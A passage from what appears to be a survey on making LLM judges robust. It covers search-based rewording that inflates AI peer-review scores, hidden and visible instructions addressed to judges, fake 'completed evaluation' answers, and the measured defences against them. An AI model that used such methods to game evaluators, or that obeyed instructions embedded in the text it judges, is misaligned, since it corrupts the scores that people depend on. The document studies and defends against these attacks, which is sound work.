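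The researchers also argue that the new abstracts weren't more fluent. They measured fluency by how predictable each abstract was to GPT-2 XL, an old language model, although predictable text isn't always clear. They report that rewriting made the abstracts slightly less fluent, but their published formula gives the lowest fluency score to the most predictable text, so the abstracts may have become more predictable.

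The best evidence from Yang, Sha and colleagues comes from a paper that tested its method on only two datasets. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first criticised this as too few for a leading conference. The revised paper described the same two datasets as complementary, and the judge repeated that description as a strength and softened its criticism. The overall rating rose from 3 to 6. Describing the datasets differently added no evidence, so at least this part of the change looks like a mistake. It was more reasonable for the judge to drop its complaint about a missing analysis of computing costs, because the program had added a discussion of them.

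Across the whole study, the search kept 49.3% of the versions that repositioned the paper against earlier work, but only 27.8% of those that polished the prose. Most versions combined several edits, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each one, but they suggest that polished prose was not the main reason for the higher scores.

The replies show that clarity can't justify everything these judges rewarded, but they don't show how much of the average gain was unjustified. To measure that, experts would have to score the soundness of both versions without knowing which was which, and neither study reports such a test. If experts also scored the revised papers higher by a similar amount, the objection would be much stronger.

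### Do the gains carry over to other judges?

An author usually doesn't know which model will judge the paper, so a search for better wording is most useful if its gains transfer to other judges. Because the search didn't use those judges' scores, a gain in them can't come from picking wordings that the first judge scored highly by chance.

In Kaneko's study, papers averaged 2.7 before the search. Afterwards, they averaged 4.2 to 4.5 with the judge used in the search and 3.2 to 3.8 with the others, so about half of the gain transferred. Yang, Sha and colleagues report average gains of 1.42 points with the original judge and 0.88 with other judges, or about 60% as much. Individual results were uneven. For example, papers revised for GPT-5-mini gained 0.93 points with Claude Sonnet 4 but only 0.13 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test was probably very small, because the individual gains are all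 multiples of one-fifteenth of a point, as three reviews of each of five papers would produce.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found that success rates generally fell with a different judge, while the average gain among successes stayed about the same. A gain usually has to be fairly large to count as a success, so the stable average is less reassuring for an author than it sounds.

Yang, Hooi and colleagues, in contrast, found low transfer between most judges and concluded that each judge has its own weaknesses. The difference may be real, since a preference for emojis could easily be specific to one model, while many models may respond to a confident account of a paper's importance. But noise could also produce low transfer. The study lists a 100% success rate with the original judge because it tests only answers that had already succeeded there. Without a second score from that judge, we can't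 tell whether the original gain was real but specific to that judge or was due to luck.

The studies also measure transfer differently, two by average gains and the others by success rates, so we can't use their figures to resolve the disagreement. For peer review, the evidence suggests that keeping the judge's identity secret would reduce the gains but not eliminate them. The strongest reviewers in these transfer tests were GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear how much an author could gain if today's best models were the reviewers.

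## How can content be hardened before the judge sees it?

Content hardening here means cleaning or restructuring a text before the judge sees it, so that wording, layout, order and embedded instructions affect the verdict less. The term has no settled definition, and this one covers everything from deleting white text to replacing a report with a small table of numbers.

Simple programs can remove some presentation effects completely, but they can't deal with paraphrase. Language models can handle paraphrase, but they may lose facts or obey instructions in the text they are cleaning. In the best direct test, a model stripped the style from chatbot answers, which removed most of the advantage the manipulated answers had. Flip rates before and after a separate cleaning step are hard to find, and most of the evidence is average scores, accuracy or correlations.

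### What should a canonical form keep?

Let N be a hardening step. Ideally, it reduces every presentation s of the same content c to a single canonical form:

N(r(c, s)) = N(r(c, s′)).

The judge then receives identical input each time, so a deterministic judge must return the same verdict. A judge with some randomness can still return different verdicts, but only as often as that randomness causes them.

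A step that replaced every report with a blank page would also meet this condition. So if contents c and c′ call for different verdicts, N must keep them apart:

N(r(c, s)) ≠ N(r(c′, s)).

In the drug-trial example, the plain, polished and reversed versions of the report should all produce the same form, as should the version with a sentence addressed to the judge, while the version with swapped numbers should produce a different one.

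Real systems meet both conditions only in part. A program can undo only the changes its programmer anticipated, and it won't match "mortality stood at 12%" with "12 of 100 died" even when they describe the same result. A language model can match them, but it may still write different forms for two paraphrases, or the same form for two different reports.

A hardening step that only partly works can make the judge less stable. Suppose rewording changes 5% of verdicts without hardening, and step N makes the two versions identical in 80% of reworded pairs. If the judge changes its verdict on 10% of the remaining pairs, the flip rate falls to 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. But if N often drops a number from one of the two versions, the judge may change its verdict on 30% of the remaining pairs, and the flip rate rises to 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

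The table shows what each step, used alone, could do to the trial report.

| Step | Harmless versions that become the same as the plain one | A mistake that would hide the swapped numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Extract visible text | The one with a sentence to the judge, if the sentence is hidden | Unlikely |
| Normalise layout | None | Separating numbers from their column headings |
| Mask names and labels | None | Masking "treated" and "untreated" |
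| Fix the order | Reverse order | Sorting the numbers but not their labels |
| Fill in a fixed record | All three, if the extraction is right | Storing only the 8-point difference |
| Rewrite neutrally | Perhaps all three | Writing only that the death rates differed |
| Extract claims | Perhaps all three | Leaving out which group each number describes |

### What can a simple program remove?

Turning each page into an image and extracting the text from that image removes instructions in white or tiny type, because only visible text is kept. Checking for white type is less reliable, because it would miss an instruction like the one in the SSRN preprint, which matched the colour of a graph. An operator could also extract the text directly from the file, compare the two versions and send any mismatch to a person.

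This step doesn't remove instructions written in visible text. It can also misread digits and drop legitimate hidden text, such as the image descriptions that blind readers rely on. Traditional character recognition can't follow instructions, but some newer tools for reading page images are language models and might follow them.

A program can also delete text according to who wrote it. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) tested this on Jev, a model that returns only a probability, an option or a score. A search program wrote outside comments that added no facts to a case but argued for a wrong decision. The comments clearly changed 75 of 216 correct decisions (34.7%), while asking the identical question again changed only 1.4%. The defence, called the Provenance Gate, blocked all of these attacks by deleting every comment from an unauthorised source, asking the model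 again and returning the new answer.

Deleting the comments leaves the same text whatever they contained, so they can't change the judge's answer. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to identical input and that the source labels are correct. The gate can't stop text inserted into the case record itself. It would remove a sentence addressed to the judge if someone posted it as a comment under the trial report, but not if the sentence were inside the report. It also discards outsiders' comments that point out real mistakes. In peer review, the authors write the whole paper, so the gate has nothing to delete.

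A short program can exactly undo the blank lines, extra spaces and indentation in RAND's tests. Lists are harder to normalise, because deleting their symbols leaves short lines that still don't look like plain prose. *Judging the Judges* recommends either normalising formatting before judging or telling judges to disregard it, because most of its judges strongly preferred headings and lists. Layout can also carry content, so a flattened table may lose the link between a number and its heading, and a change in indentation can change what code does.

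Masking names, dates and source labels prevents the kind of bias that *The Silent Judge* found. In *SGHA*, Gharat and Komiyama (2026) hid the names of competing systems when five frontier models rated the research problems those systems wrote. Masking can't hide a recognisable style, and it may remove relevant information, such as a date.

It can also make the correct verdict impossible to determine. Suppose a program calls the first group in the trial report "A" and the second "B". The reverse-order report and the report with swapped numbers then both read "Of 100 A patients, 20 died. Of 100 B patients, 12 died." The correct verdict is "supported" for the first report and "not supported" for the second, but no judge could tell them apart.

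A fixed order, such as always putting the treated group first, makes the reversed report identical to the plain one. It suits independent facts but can disrupt an argument or a sequence of events. When the judge compares two answers, a fixed order keeps the verdict the same however the answers arrive, but if the judge favours the first position, the same answer benefits every time. A random order spreads that advantage across many comparisons, although any single verdict then depends partly on chance.

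These programs don't interpret the text, so they can't follow instructions embedded in it. An author may still be able to exploit a badly chosen rule. For example, if answers appear in alphabetical order, an author can pick an opening word that puts their answer first.

### Reducing a report to a fixed record

A fixed record replaces prose with named fields. The trial needs only three:

| Group | Patients | Deaths |
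|---|---:|---:|
| Treated | 100 | 12 |
| Untreated | 100 | 20 |

All four harmless versions should produce this record, while the swapped report gives 20 deaths in the first row and 12 in the second. A program can then compare the two death rates, so this question no longer needs a language-model judge.

The weak point is the model that fills in the fields. An instruction can't pass through a field that accepts only whole numbers, but it could lead the model to enter the wrong number. A free-text "notes" field would let the whole instruction through.

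Gharat and Komiyama's system turns statements in research papers into records of a subject, a relation and an object, with further fields for conditions, polarity and confidence so that qualifications can be recorded. Each record includes the supporting passage, and a program discards the record if that passage isn't in the paper. This check catches invented quotations, but not records that pair a genuine quotation with a wrong number. An embedded instruction would also pass, since it is in the paper.

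The system produced valid records for 1,044 of 1,250 selected papers, so about one in six dropped out. An operator needs a rule for such cases, and sending them to a person is safer than filling the gaps with a default value. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, ran into trouble with a default value. It reduced free-text answers to five labels, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". When the label for a disagreement came back in Russian, Arabic, Bengali or French, the scoring program didn't recognise it and recorded "neutral". This affected 4.92% of all responses before the researchers corrected it. The error affected only disagreements, so it made responses in some languages look less critical than they were.

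Records leave out emphasis, reasoning and the quality of the explanation. That doesn't matter for counting deaths, but it makes records unsuitable for grading an essay on clarity.

### Does neutral rewriting work?

In neutral rewriting, a language model restates a text in a plain, standard style. This works on any kind of prose and can reduce the effects of tone, padding and layout at once. But the model may word two versions of the same report differently, so the output isn't a true canonical form.

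The best evidence comes from the study of BITE, the program that searched for stylistic edits to chatbot answers and usually raised their scores. Yang and colleagues had a model remove stylistic features from both the manipulated answers and the good answers they were based on. The study doesn't split these results by judge. Single answers received scores from 1 to 9. In the pairwise tests, a negative score means the answer usually lost to a reference answer.

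| Test | Unaltered: before | Unaltered: after | Manipulated: before | Manipulated: after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval, single | 6.35 | 6.29 | 8.55 | 6.67 |
| Arena-Hard, single | 6.09 | 5.45 | 8.50 | 5.51 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | −0.83 | −0.95 | 0.27 | −0.92 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | −1.00 | −1.14 | 0.55 | −1.07 |

Style removal eliminated 83% of the manipulated answers' advantage in the first test and 95–98% in the others. It also lowered the unaltered answers' scores in every test, by as much as 0.64 points on Arena-Hard. The researchers call this drop degradation but note that there is no true score to compare with. The rewriting may have damaged good explanations or removed an undeserved bonus for style.

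After rewriting, the average scores for unaltered and manipulated answers are close, but the scores for individual answers can't be. On Arena-Hard, the standard deviation of the single-answer scores after style removal was 2.84 for unaltered answers and 1.14 for manipulated ones. If the rewriter had reduced both versions of each answer to the same text, the standard deviations would be about equal. If both figures cover the same answers, the scores for the two versions must typically differ by at least 2.84 − 1.14 = 1.7 points. Perhaps some of BITE's edits improved weak answers in ways that the rewriting didn't undo.

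Rewriting still worked far better than adjusting the scores afterwards. When the researchers estimated and subtracted the effect of features such as length and headings, the manipulated answers' average AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 8.55 to 8.57.

The published description suggests that BITE tuned its answers against the judge alone, before any rewriting. An author who could test edits on the rewriter and judge together might find some that still work after rewriting. The researchers recommend rewriting only for some simple tasks, because it adds cost and can distort normal answers.

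Kaneko found a weaker effect on papers whose abstracts a search program had reworded to get higher review scores. Paraphrasing the abstract again before review undid only part of the gain. Paraphrasing random paragraphs elsewhere in the paper also lowered the scores, though by less. Those paragraphs had no tuned wording to remove, so its removal can't explain the whole drop. Paraphrasing may lower the scores of such papers in general, or the tuned abstract may work best with the original text around it.

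Rewriting can't help much when the judge doesn't understand the content. *RealMath-Eval* selected 72 student maths answers on which the judge's score had been wrong by at least two points, and put them into a standard format. The judge was still wrong by that much on 88.9% of them and gave the exact score on only two. Even this small improvement could be chance, because cases chosen for their large errors tend to have smaller errors when scored again.

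### What does the rewriter change?

Language models change a text's style even when asked only to rewrite it. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The prompts asked the models to improve the story, to improve it while keeping the author's voice, or just to rewrite it. Even with the plain rewrite prompt, all three models shifted 13 measures of style in the same direction, for example towards longer words and fewer contractions. Asking them to keep the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller.

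After the models rewrote them, the stories were more alike in style and much harder to match to their originals. This consistency is part of what a canonical form needs, but the models also removed words such as "because" that state how one thing led to another. Losing these words could matter a great deal in an argument, although the study covers only stories, and judges didn't score them.

A rewriter might also make the opposite error by turning the two death counts into "treatment reduced mortality from 20% to 12%". This sounds neutral but adds a causal claim that the plain report doesn't make. If the rubric covers whether the evidence shows causation, the rewriter has changed the content.

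An embedded instruction can also steer the rewriter, since it is a language model that reads the same text the judge would have read. The rewriter might alter a number or restate the instruction as one of the report's findings. The judge would then see an ordinary paragraph with no sign of the attack. A program can at least check that every number in the rewritten text also appears in the original, but in the trial this wouldn't reveal that two numbers had been swapped.

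### Splitting the text into claims

Claim extraction breaks a text into short statements that make sense on their own. A system then finds evidence for each claim, checks the claim against it and combines the results. The trial report would become "12 of the 100 treated patients died" and "20 of the 100 untreated patients died". This leaves little of the original tone, order or repetition to influence the judge. Each claim has to name its group, because "12 patients died" and "20 patients died" fit the swapped report equally well.

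Splitting also breaks the links between claims. Both statements about the trial can be true, but neither alone shows that fewer treated patients died, so the system still has to compare them. The choice of evidence also matters, because the claims in the swapped report would fail a check against the hospital's records but pass a check against the swapped report itself.

Extractors mostly fail by missing claims. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested them on scientific peer reviews in *Peerify* using F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted claims that are right) with recall (the share of real claims that the extractor finds). Qwen3-4B scored 0.707, o4-mini 0.895 and GPT-5-mini 0.915. The small Qwen model's precision was 0.889, which implies a recall of about 0.59, so it missed roughly four claims in ten. The researchers still chose it because the stronger models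 cost more and have usage limits. Their system then discards speculative statements, which could remove a careful reviewer's doubts.

An accurate list of claims can still lead to a wrong verdict, because checking the extracted claims was also difficult. On 175 claims where two sets of labels agreed, the best of five models working from retrieved passages chose the correct label from four options only 51.4% of the time.

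If the extractor lists an embedded instruction as a claim, the check against evidence will probably reject it. An instruction that makes the extractor omit an inconvenient claim is more dangerous, because the later steps receive only the extractor's output.

### Claim by claim or as a whole?

Whether judging claim by claim improves accuracy depends on which text the judge splits and what the rubric rewards. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four ways of checking an answer against a reference text: splitting the answer into claims, splitting the reference, splitting both, and judging the answer as a whole (holistic judging). Each comparison used the same judge, inputs and level of detail in the instructions.

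The table shows the range of accuracy across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA were mostly common misconceptions. The incomplete answers in ASQA and QAMPARI contained only the first half of the required facts, and their correct label was "partially supported".

| What the judge splits | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The answer | 96.3–97.8% | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% |
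| Nothing (holistic) | 93.0–97.0% | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% |
| The reference | 95.5–98.5% | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% |
| Both | 96.8–98.0% | 75.5–90.0% | 98.3–99.3% |

Splitting the answer into claims did badly on ASQA because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 87% when it split the reference. Similarly, a trial report might give the 12 deaths among treated patients and leave out the other group. Checking the report's claims would find no error, but working through the full trial data would reveal the omission.

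Splitting the reference used 28–29% more tokens than holistic judging on ASQA and isn't always the better choice. Zhang also labelled 60 answers personally, accepting some that were correct but incomplete. By those labels, splitting the answer came first for all three judges and splitting the reference came last. The methods differed by only a few answers, but the results show that the best method depends on whether the rubric demands completeness.

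The experiment is weaker evidence about content hardening than it seems, because the judge still saw the original text. The requested output also put the verdict before the list of claims, so the list may often have come too late to influence the verdict.

Zhang's small stability test found no clear benefit from splitting the answer either. Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 judged answers again after Zhang added either a filler sentence or an irrelevant note in the reference. The published rates add up to 12 changed verdicts out of 360 when the judge split the answer and 15 out of 360 when it judged holistically. Without a noise floor, even these few changes may be unrelated to the added text.

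*Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence for systems that separate extraction from checking. The researchers took 100 questions with correct answers and made five versions of each answer: a faithful paraphrase and four with progressively more factual errors. They measured how closely each method's ranking of the versions matched the amount of error. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score fell each time errors were added.

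The correlation was −0.86 when Llama 3.3 70B judged the answers directly, and −0.94 when it only split them into statements for a separate model to compare with the correct answer. A similar system with GPT-4o-mini reached −0.95 and gave the paraphrases an average score close to the maximum, so it seems to have been stable as well as sensitive. The comparison somewhat favours claim extraction, because the errors were changes to individual facts, which such a system is designed to count. The separate checking model may also account for part of the gain.

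### How to test a hardening step

A tester can have the judge read the originals, harmless versions and label-changing controls from an ordinary stability test, both with and without hardening. The tester should also run the hardening step more than once on identical originals, because a language model that cleans text adds noise of its own. Here are invented results for two methods.

| Result | No hardening | Method A | Method B |
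|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Originals judged correctly | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| Flips on identical input | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Flips after harmless changes | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Controls noticed | 85% | 84% | 60% |

Method B has the lowest flip rate, but with it the judge misses 25 more controls per hundred than it does without hardening. Method A is better for most purposes because its flip rate is close to its noise floor and the judge still detects almost as many controls as without hardening.

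When the judge misses a control, the tester can compare the hardened versions of the original and the control. If they are identical, the hardening step erased the difference. If they still differ in the relevant fact, the judge failed to detect it. The same comparison on harmless pairs shows how often the step produces a single canonical form.

Counting flips in each direction separately also helps. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each judge's verdict on noisy text with its verdict on the clean version, and counts new accusations of bias separately from those that disappear. Suppose hardening changes 12 verdicts from "not supported" to "supported" and only 2 the other way. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time, so hardening has probably made the judge more lenient, perhaps by deleting caveats.

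The controls should include small changes as well as obvious ones. A hardening step that rounds every count to the nearest ten would pass the swapped-number test, because 12 and 20 become 10 and 20. But it would turn both 19 and 21 deaths among treated patients into 20, even though the two counts have different correct verdicts. The number of controls also matters, because even if hardening loses none of 100, the true loss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

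Controls can also be faulty. In one of Zhang's tests, replacing the reference with one from another example changed at most 5% of verdicts on TruthfulQA, although removing the reference cut accuracy to 55–75%. An irrelevant reference should have changed many more verdicts. Each question appeared twice in the test, so the replacement may sometimes have been the same reference.

A defence needs to be tested against new attacks, found while it is in place. For comparison with their gate, Wang and colleagues told Jev that outside comments must not change its answer. This blocked 55% of the attacks they had already found. But when their program searched again with the instruction in place, it still succeeded on 14 of 59 cases, compared with 20 before. A hardening step that relies on a language model could likewise block many old attacks but do much worse against an author who can keep testing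 new ones.

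## How can the judge and its procedure be made more stable?

The most promising changes are limiting the rubric to content, having the judge reason before giving its verdict, and training it on pairs in which the worse answer looks better, though none of these helps every judge. Asking the same judge again mainly removes noise. Defences against embedded instructions have done worse. In the main comparison, those that stopped many attacks also rejected or distorted a large share of ordinary cases.

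Hardly anyone has tested these remedies against an author who knows about them, so most of the results below are best cases.

### Repeated calls and panels

Taking the majority verdict from repeated readings reduces random error but makes a systematic bias more consistent, because it favours the verdict the judge already tends to give. If a judge has a 70% chance of getting an item right on each reading, the majority of three readings will be right 78% of the time, and the majority of seven 87%. If it has only a 30% chance on another item, the majority will be right 22% of the time with three readings and 13% with seven.

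This is why taking the majority of three readings barely helped GPT-4o-mini judge replies that opened with a token refusal. Repetition did give some warning, though, as Zhou and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with itself on 10.0% of those replies, compared with 0.5% of the originals. Llama Guard 4 disagreed with itself on only 0.33% of the altered replies, so repeating its readings gave no such warning.

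A panel of different models can also cancel biases that its members don't share. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of items, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4% when their errors are independent and on 20% when they all make the same mistakes. Real panels fall in between, and Mueller's results suggest that language models share many errors. Four of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* strongly preferred markdown (text with headings and lists), so a majority vote of the five would also strongly favor it.

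*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends that anyone who combines judges report how far the judges' errors depend on each other. Choosing judges with opposite biases is better than choosing them by brand, but it requires measuring each judge's biases first.

### Nine strategies on five judges

The broadest comparison of remedies is in *Judging the Judges*, which tested a plain prompt and eight alternatives:

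- judging both orders and calling any disagreement a tie
- a majority vote of three calls to one judge at different temperatures
- a panel of judges from different developers
- a rubric with five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5
- step-by-step reasoning before the verdict
- comparison with a reference answer
- a cheap combination of the rubric, reasoning and both orders, using two calls
- a fuller combination.

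The paper gives accuracy figures for only four of the eight, so it offers little evidence on panels, repeated calls or reference answers. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label on 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, and the correct label on about 200 pairs from LLMBar.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Cheap combination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
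| **MT-Bench** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| **LLMBar** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
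| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The cheap combination did best on MT-Bench for three judges. The gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons, but Llama's gain does not. Flash beat the more expensive judges, a result the paper emphasises, but it led Claude by only 1.5 points, and each figure has a margin of about 5 points. Its price is a stronger reason to use it, at about $0.001 per comparison instead of $0.015.

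On LLMBar, where every tie counts as an error, Llama lost 13 points under the same combination. The paper's text reports a loss of 4 to 13 points from swapping alone, but its table shows smaller losses from swapping, and the 13 is Llama's loss under the combination.

The MT-Bench gains are also harder to interpret because many of those pairs are ties in the human labels. The combination raised Flash's share of ties from 4% to 16% and Llama's from 4% to 20%, which may account for part of their improvement. The extra ties can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o also returned many more ties without clearly improving, and Claude improved while returning half as many.

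Having the judge reason before it gives a verdict is the safest of the four remedies. It needs only one call, though a longer one, and it did not lower any judge's accuracy on either benchmark. I would try it first, but most of the gains are small, the experiments date from April to June 2025, and many newer models already reason before answering.

### Better agreement, same biases

A judge can agree more with people without becoming less biased. Most of these judges chose the markdown version far more often than people did. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose measures this preference. Reasoning lowered it from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cheap combination raised Claude's agreement the most, but it also increased Claude's preference for markdown to 0.73.

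The study measured length bias in the same way, using 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. A positive score means the judge favoured the longer answer.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning | Cheap combination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
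| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The paper's corrected figures show that three of the five judges favoured longer answers under the plain prompt. Reasoning and the combination each moved four of the five further towards the longer answer. One summary passage says that all the judges preferred concise answers, but this seems to be left over from an earlier calculation that confused length with position.

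Perhaps a judge that has to discuss completeness gives a padded answer more praise. The judges could still recognise real completeness, since with the plain prompt they chose a full answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time.

### What to do when the two orders disagree

When the two orders give different winners, *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks one of the two answers at random instead of declaring a tie. If one answer is always better and the judge always picks a winner, exactly one of the two conflicting verdicts is correct. The expected accuracy is therefore the average of the accuracy in the two orders, so this rule avoids the LLMBar penalty. But repeating the comparison may give a different winner, which is hard to defend if the verdict decides someone's grade.

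Averaging a judge's probabilities over both answer orders gives a result that doesn't depend on which answer comes first. If a judge gives answer X an 80% chance of being better when X comes first and a 50% chance when X comes second, the average is 65%. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (Li, Peng and Xu, 2026) describes a more elaborate system with the same property, in which swapping the answers can't change the strength of the preference. In tests with two small judges and four benchmarks, it beat the best competing method by 0.87 to 7.32 points.

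This symmetry removes position bias by design, but a judge that prefers long answers will still prefer them in both orders.

### Narrower rubrics and evidence first

A rubric can list features for the judge to ignore. The best example is the content-only rubric, which prevented most of GPT-4o-mini's token-refusal flips and needed no extra calls. A more detailed rubric isn't necessarily better, since the five-criterion rubric in the nine-strategy comparison helped little and lowered Llama's LLMBar accuracy by 8 points.

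Another approach is to set the criteria before comparing answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges write a rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. This substantially reduced inconsistent preferences, probably because the rubric kept the judge's standards from changing between pairs.

A new prompt can also make a model worse at tasks it used to handle well. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added generic rules to a prompt for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the number of answers that met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 of 30 to 9. The model was answering questions, not judging, but the result is a good reason to rerun ordinary items after changing a judge's rubric.

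Collecting evidence before the verdict has produced conflicting results. Tapwal and colleagues found that Proof-Before-Preference made small judges less sensitive to labels and padding. But *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) reports that a similar procedure lowered agreement by 4 to 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and raised inconsistency between the two orders by 8 to 10 points. In that version, one call extracts the evidence and another decides without seeing the original answers. Any evidence the first call misses is lost, which could matter more for a strong judge that would have found it in the original answers.

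None of these tests involved an author searching for wording that beats the new rubric or procedure.

### Subtracting the effect of style

An operator can also leave the judge alone and correct its results afterwards. A simple model for length is

log-odds that X beats Y = d + βL,

where d is the preference for X at equal length, L is how much longer X is, and β is the effect of length, estimated from many comparisons. Suppose X wins 70% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, and length contributes 0.50 of that. Without the length advantage, the log-odds are 0.35 and X would win about 59% of the time. Length-controlled win rates, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, apply this idea to chatbot leaderboards.

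The correction suits rankings based on many comparisons better than single verdicts. It can remove deserved credit, because a longer answer may be more complete. It also adjusts only for the features in its model, so an author can switch to others. This type of adjustment left BITE's inflated AlpacaEval scores almost unchanged.

### Defences against embedded instructions

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, a program that tests judges against 15 attacks. Eight use fixed changes, such as added instructions, imitations of a finished evaluation or an empty answer. The other seven search for effective text. The attacker controls only the submitted answer, which is deliberately poor.

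The most successful attack combined several simpler ones. On translation tasks, averaged over four small judges, it succeeded 94.55% of the time when the judge scored a poor answer on its own and 51.06% when the judge compared that answer with a good reference.

The first figure is easy to misread. An attack on a single score succeeds if

0.1 × (change in score) − (change in measured quality)

is positive. Suppose the judge gives a text 3 out of 10 both before and after the attack, while the added words lower an automatic quality measure from 0.6 to 0.5. The result is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1, so the attack counts as a success although the score never moved. Even GPT-5 had an average success rate of 82.82% over seven attacks on this measure, with a fairly small average effect of 0.12 on a 0–1 scale.

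The pairwise figure is clearer, but it counts every failure to choose the reference, including mistakes the judge would have made anyway. For a judge that always picked the first answer, the figure would be 50% even without an attack.

Li and colleagues tested eight defences. Three look for suspicious text before judging:

- **Perplexity filter:** rejects text that a language model finds too unpredictable, which should catch nonsense phrases from an automated search.
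- **Windowed perplexity filter:** checks the text in sections, so that a short attack can't hide in a long answer.
- **Model-based detector:** asks a language model whether the text contains an attack.

The others change the prompt or the way the model reads it:

- **Retokenisation:** splits words into unusual pieces, to disrupt finely tuned attacks.
- **Delimiters:** mark where the judged text begins and ends.
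- **Repeated instructions:** state the task again after the judged text.
- **Warning:** tells the judge to beware of instructions in the text.
- **Structured separation:** puts instructions and data in separate fields and removes reserved markers from the data. This is adapted from a method called StruQ.

Without a defence, attacks on translation judges succeeded 59.7% of the time. The last column shows the share of harmless texts accepted for the three detectors, and how well the judge's ordinary scores were preserved for the other defences.

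| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary performance kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Model-based detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Structured separation | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Warning | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Repeated instructions | 63.8% | 92.2% |

Marking the boundary between instructions and data, or structured separation, did almost nothing in this test. The paper reports that it reduced the rate by 6.5 points, but that implies an undefended rate of 66.3%, while the results for every other defence imply 59.7%. Measured against 59.7%, it made no difference. The test used an unmodified judge model, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained one to respect the separation.

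Li and colleagues recommend the model-based detector as the best compromise. Their measure is the average of the attack success rate and the loss of ordinary performance, so lower is better. The detector scores 30.3%. By the same formula, using no defence scores about 29.9%, which is better than all eight defences.

The rarer attacks are, the more harmless submissions the detector rejects for each attack it stops. If 10 of 1,000 submissions contained an attack, then at the rates in the table the detector would stop about three attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and reject 330 harmless submissions. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because the published averages and spreads are consistent with as few as five harmless texts for each of the six translation directions. A newer detector might do much better.

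None of the attackers knew which defence was in place, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. The closest they came to testing an attacker who did was an attack on PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud. Simple attacks hardly changed its scores, and a search guided by those scores didn't raise them reliably. Adding long, repetitive text to the search result moved the overall score, from about 4 to 8 out of 10 depending on the length. This test used a single flawed answer, but it shows why resisting standard attacks is weak evidence of security.

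### The prompt template matters too

Changing the judge's prompt had a larger effect than adding delimiters or warnings. The next table shows how often four small judges failed to choose the reference translation when the poor answer imitated a completed evaluation. The first three prompt templates are in common use, and the last came from an automated search.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
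|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 96.25% | 49.2% | 14.17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

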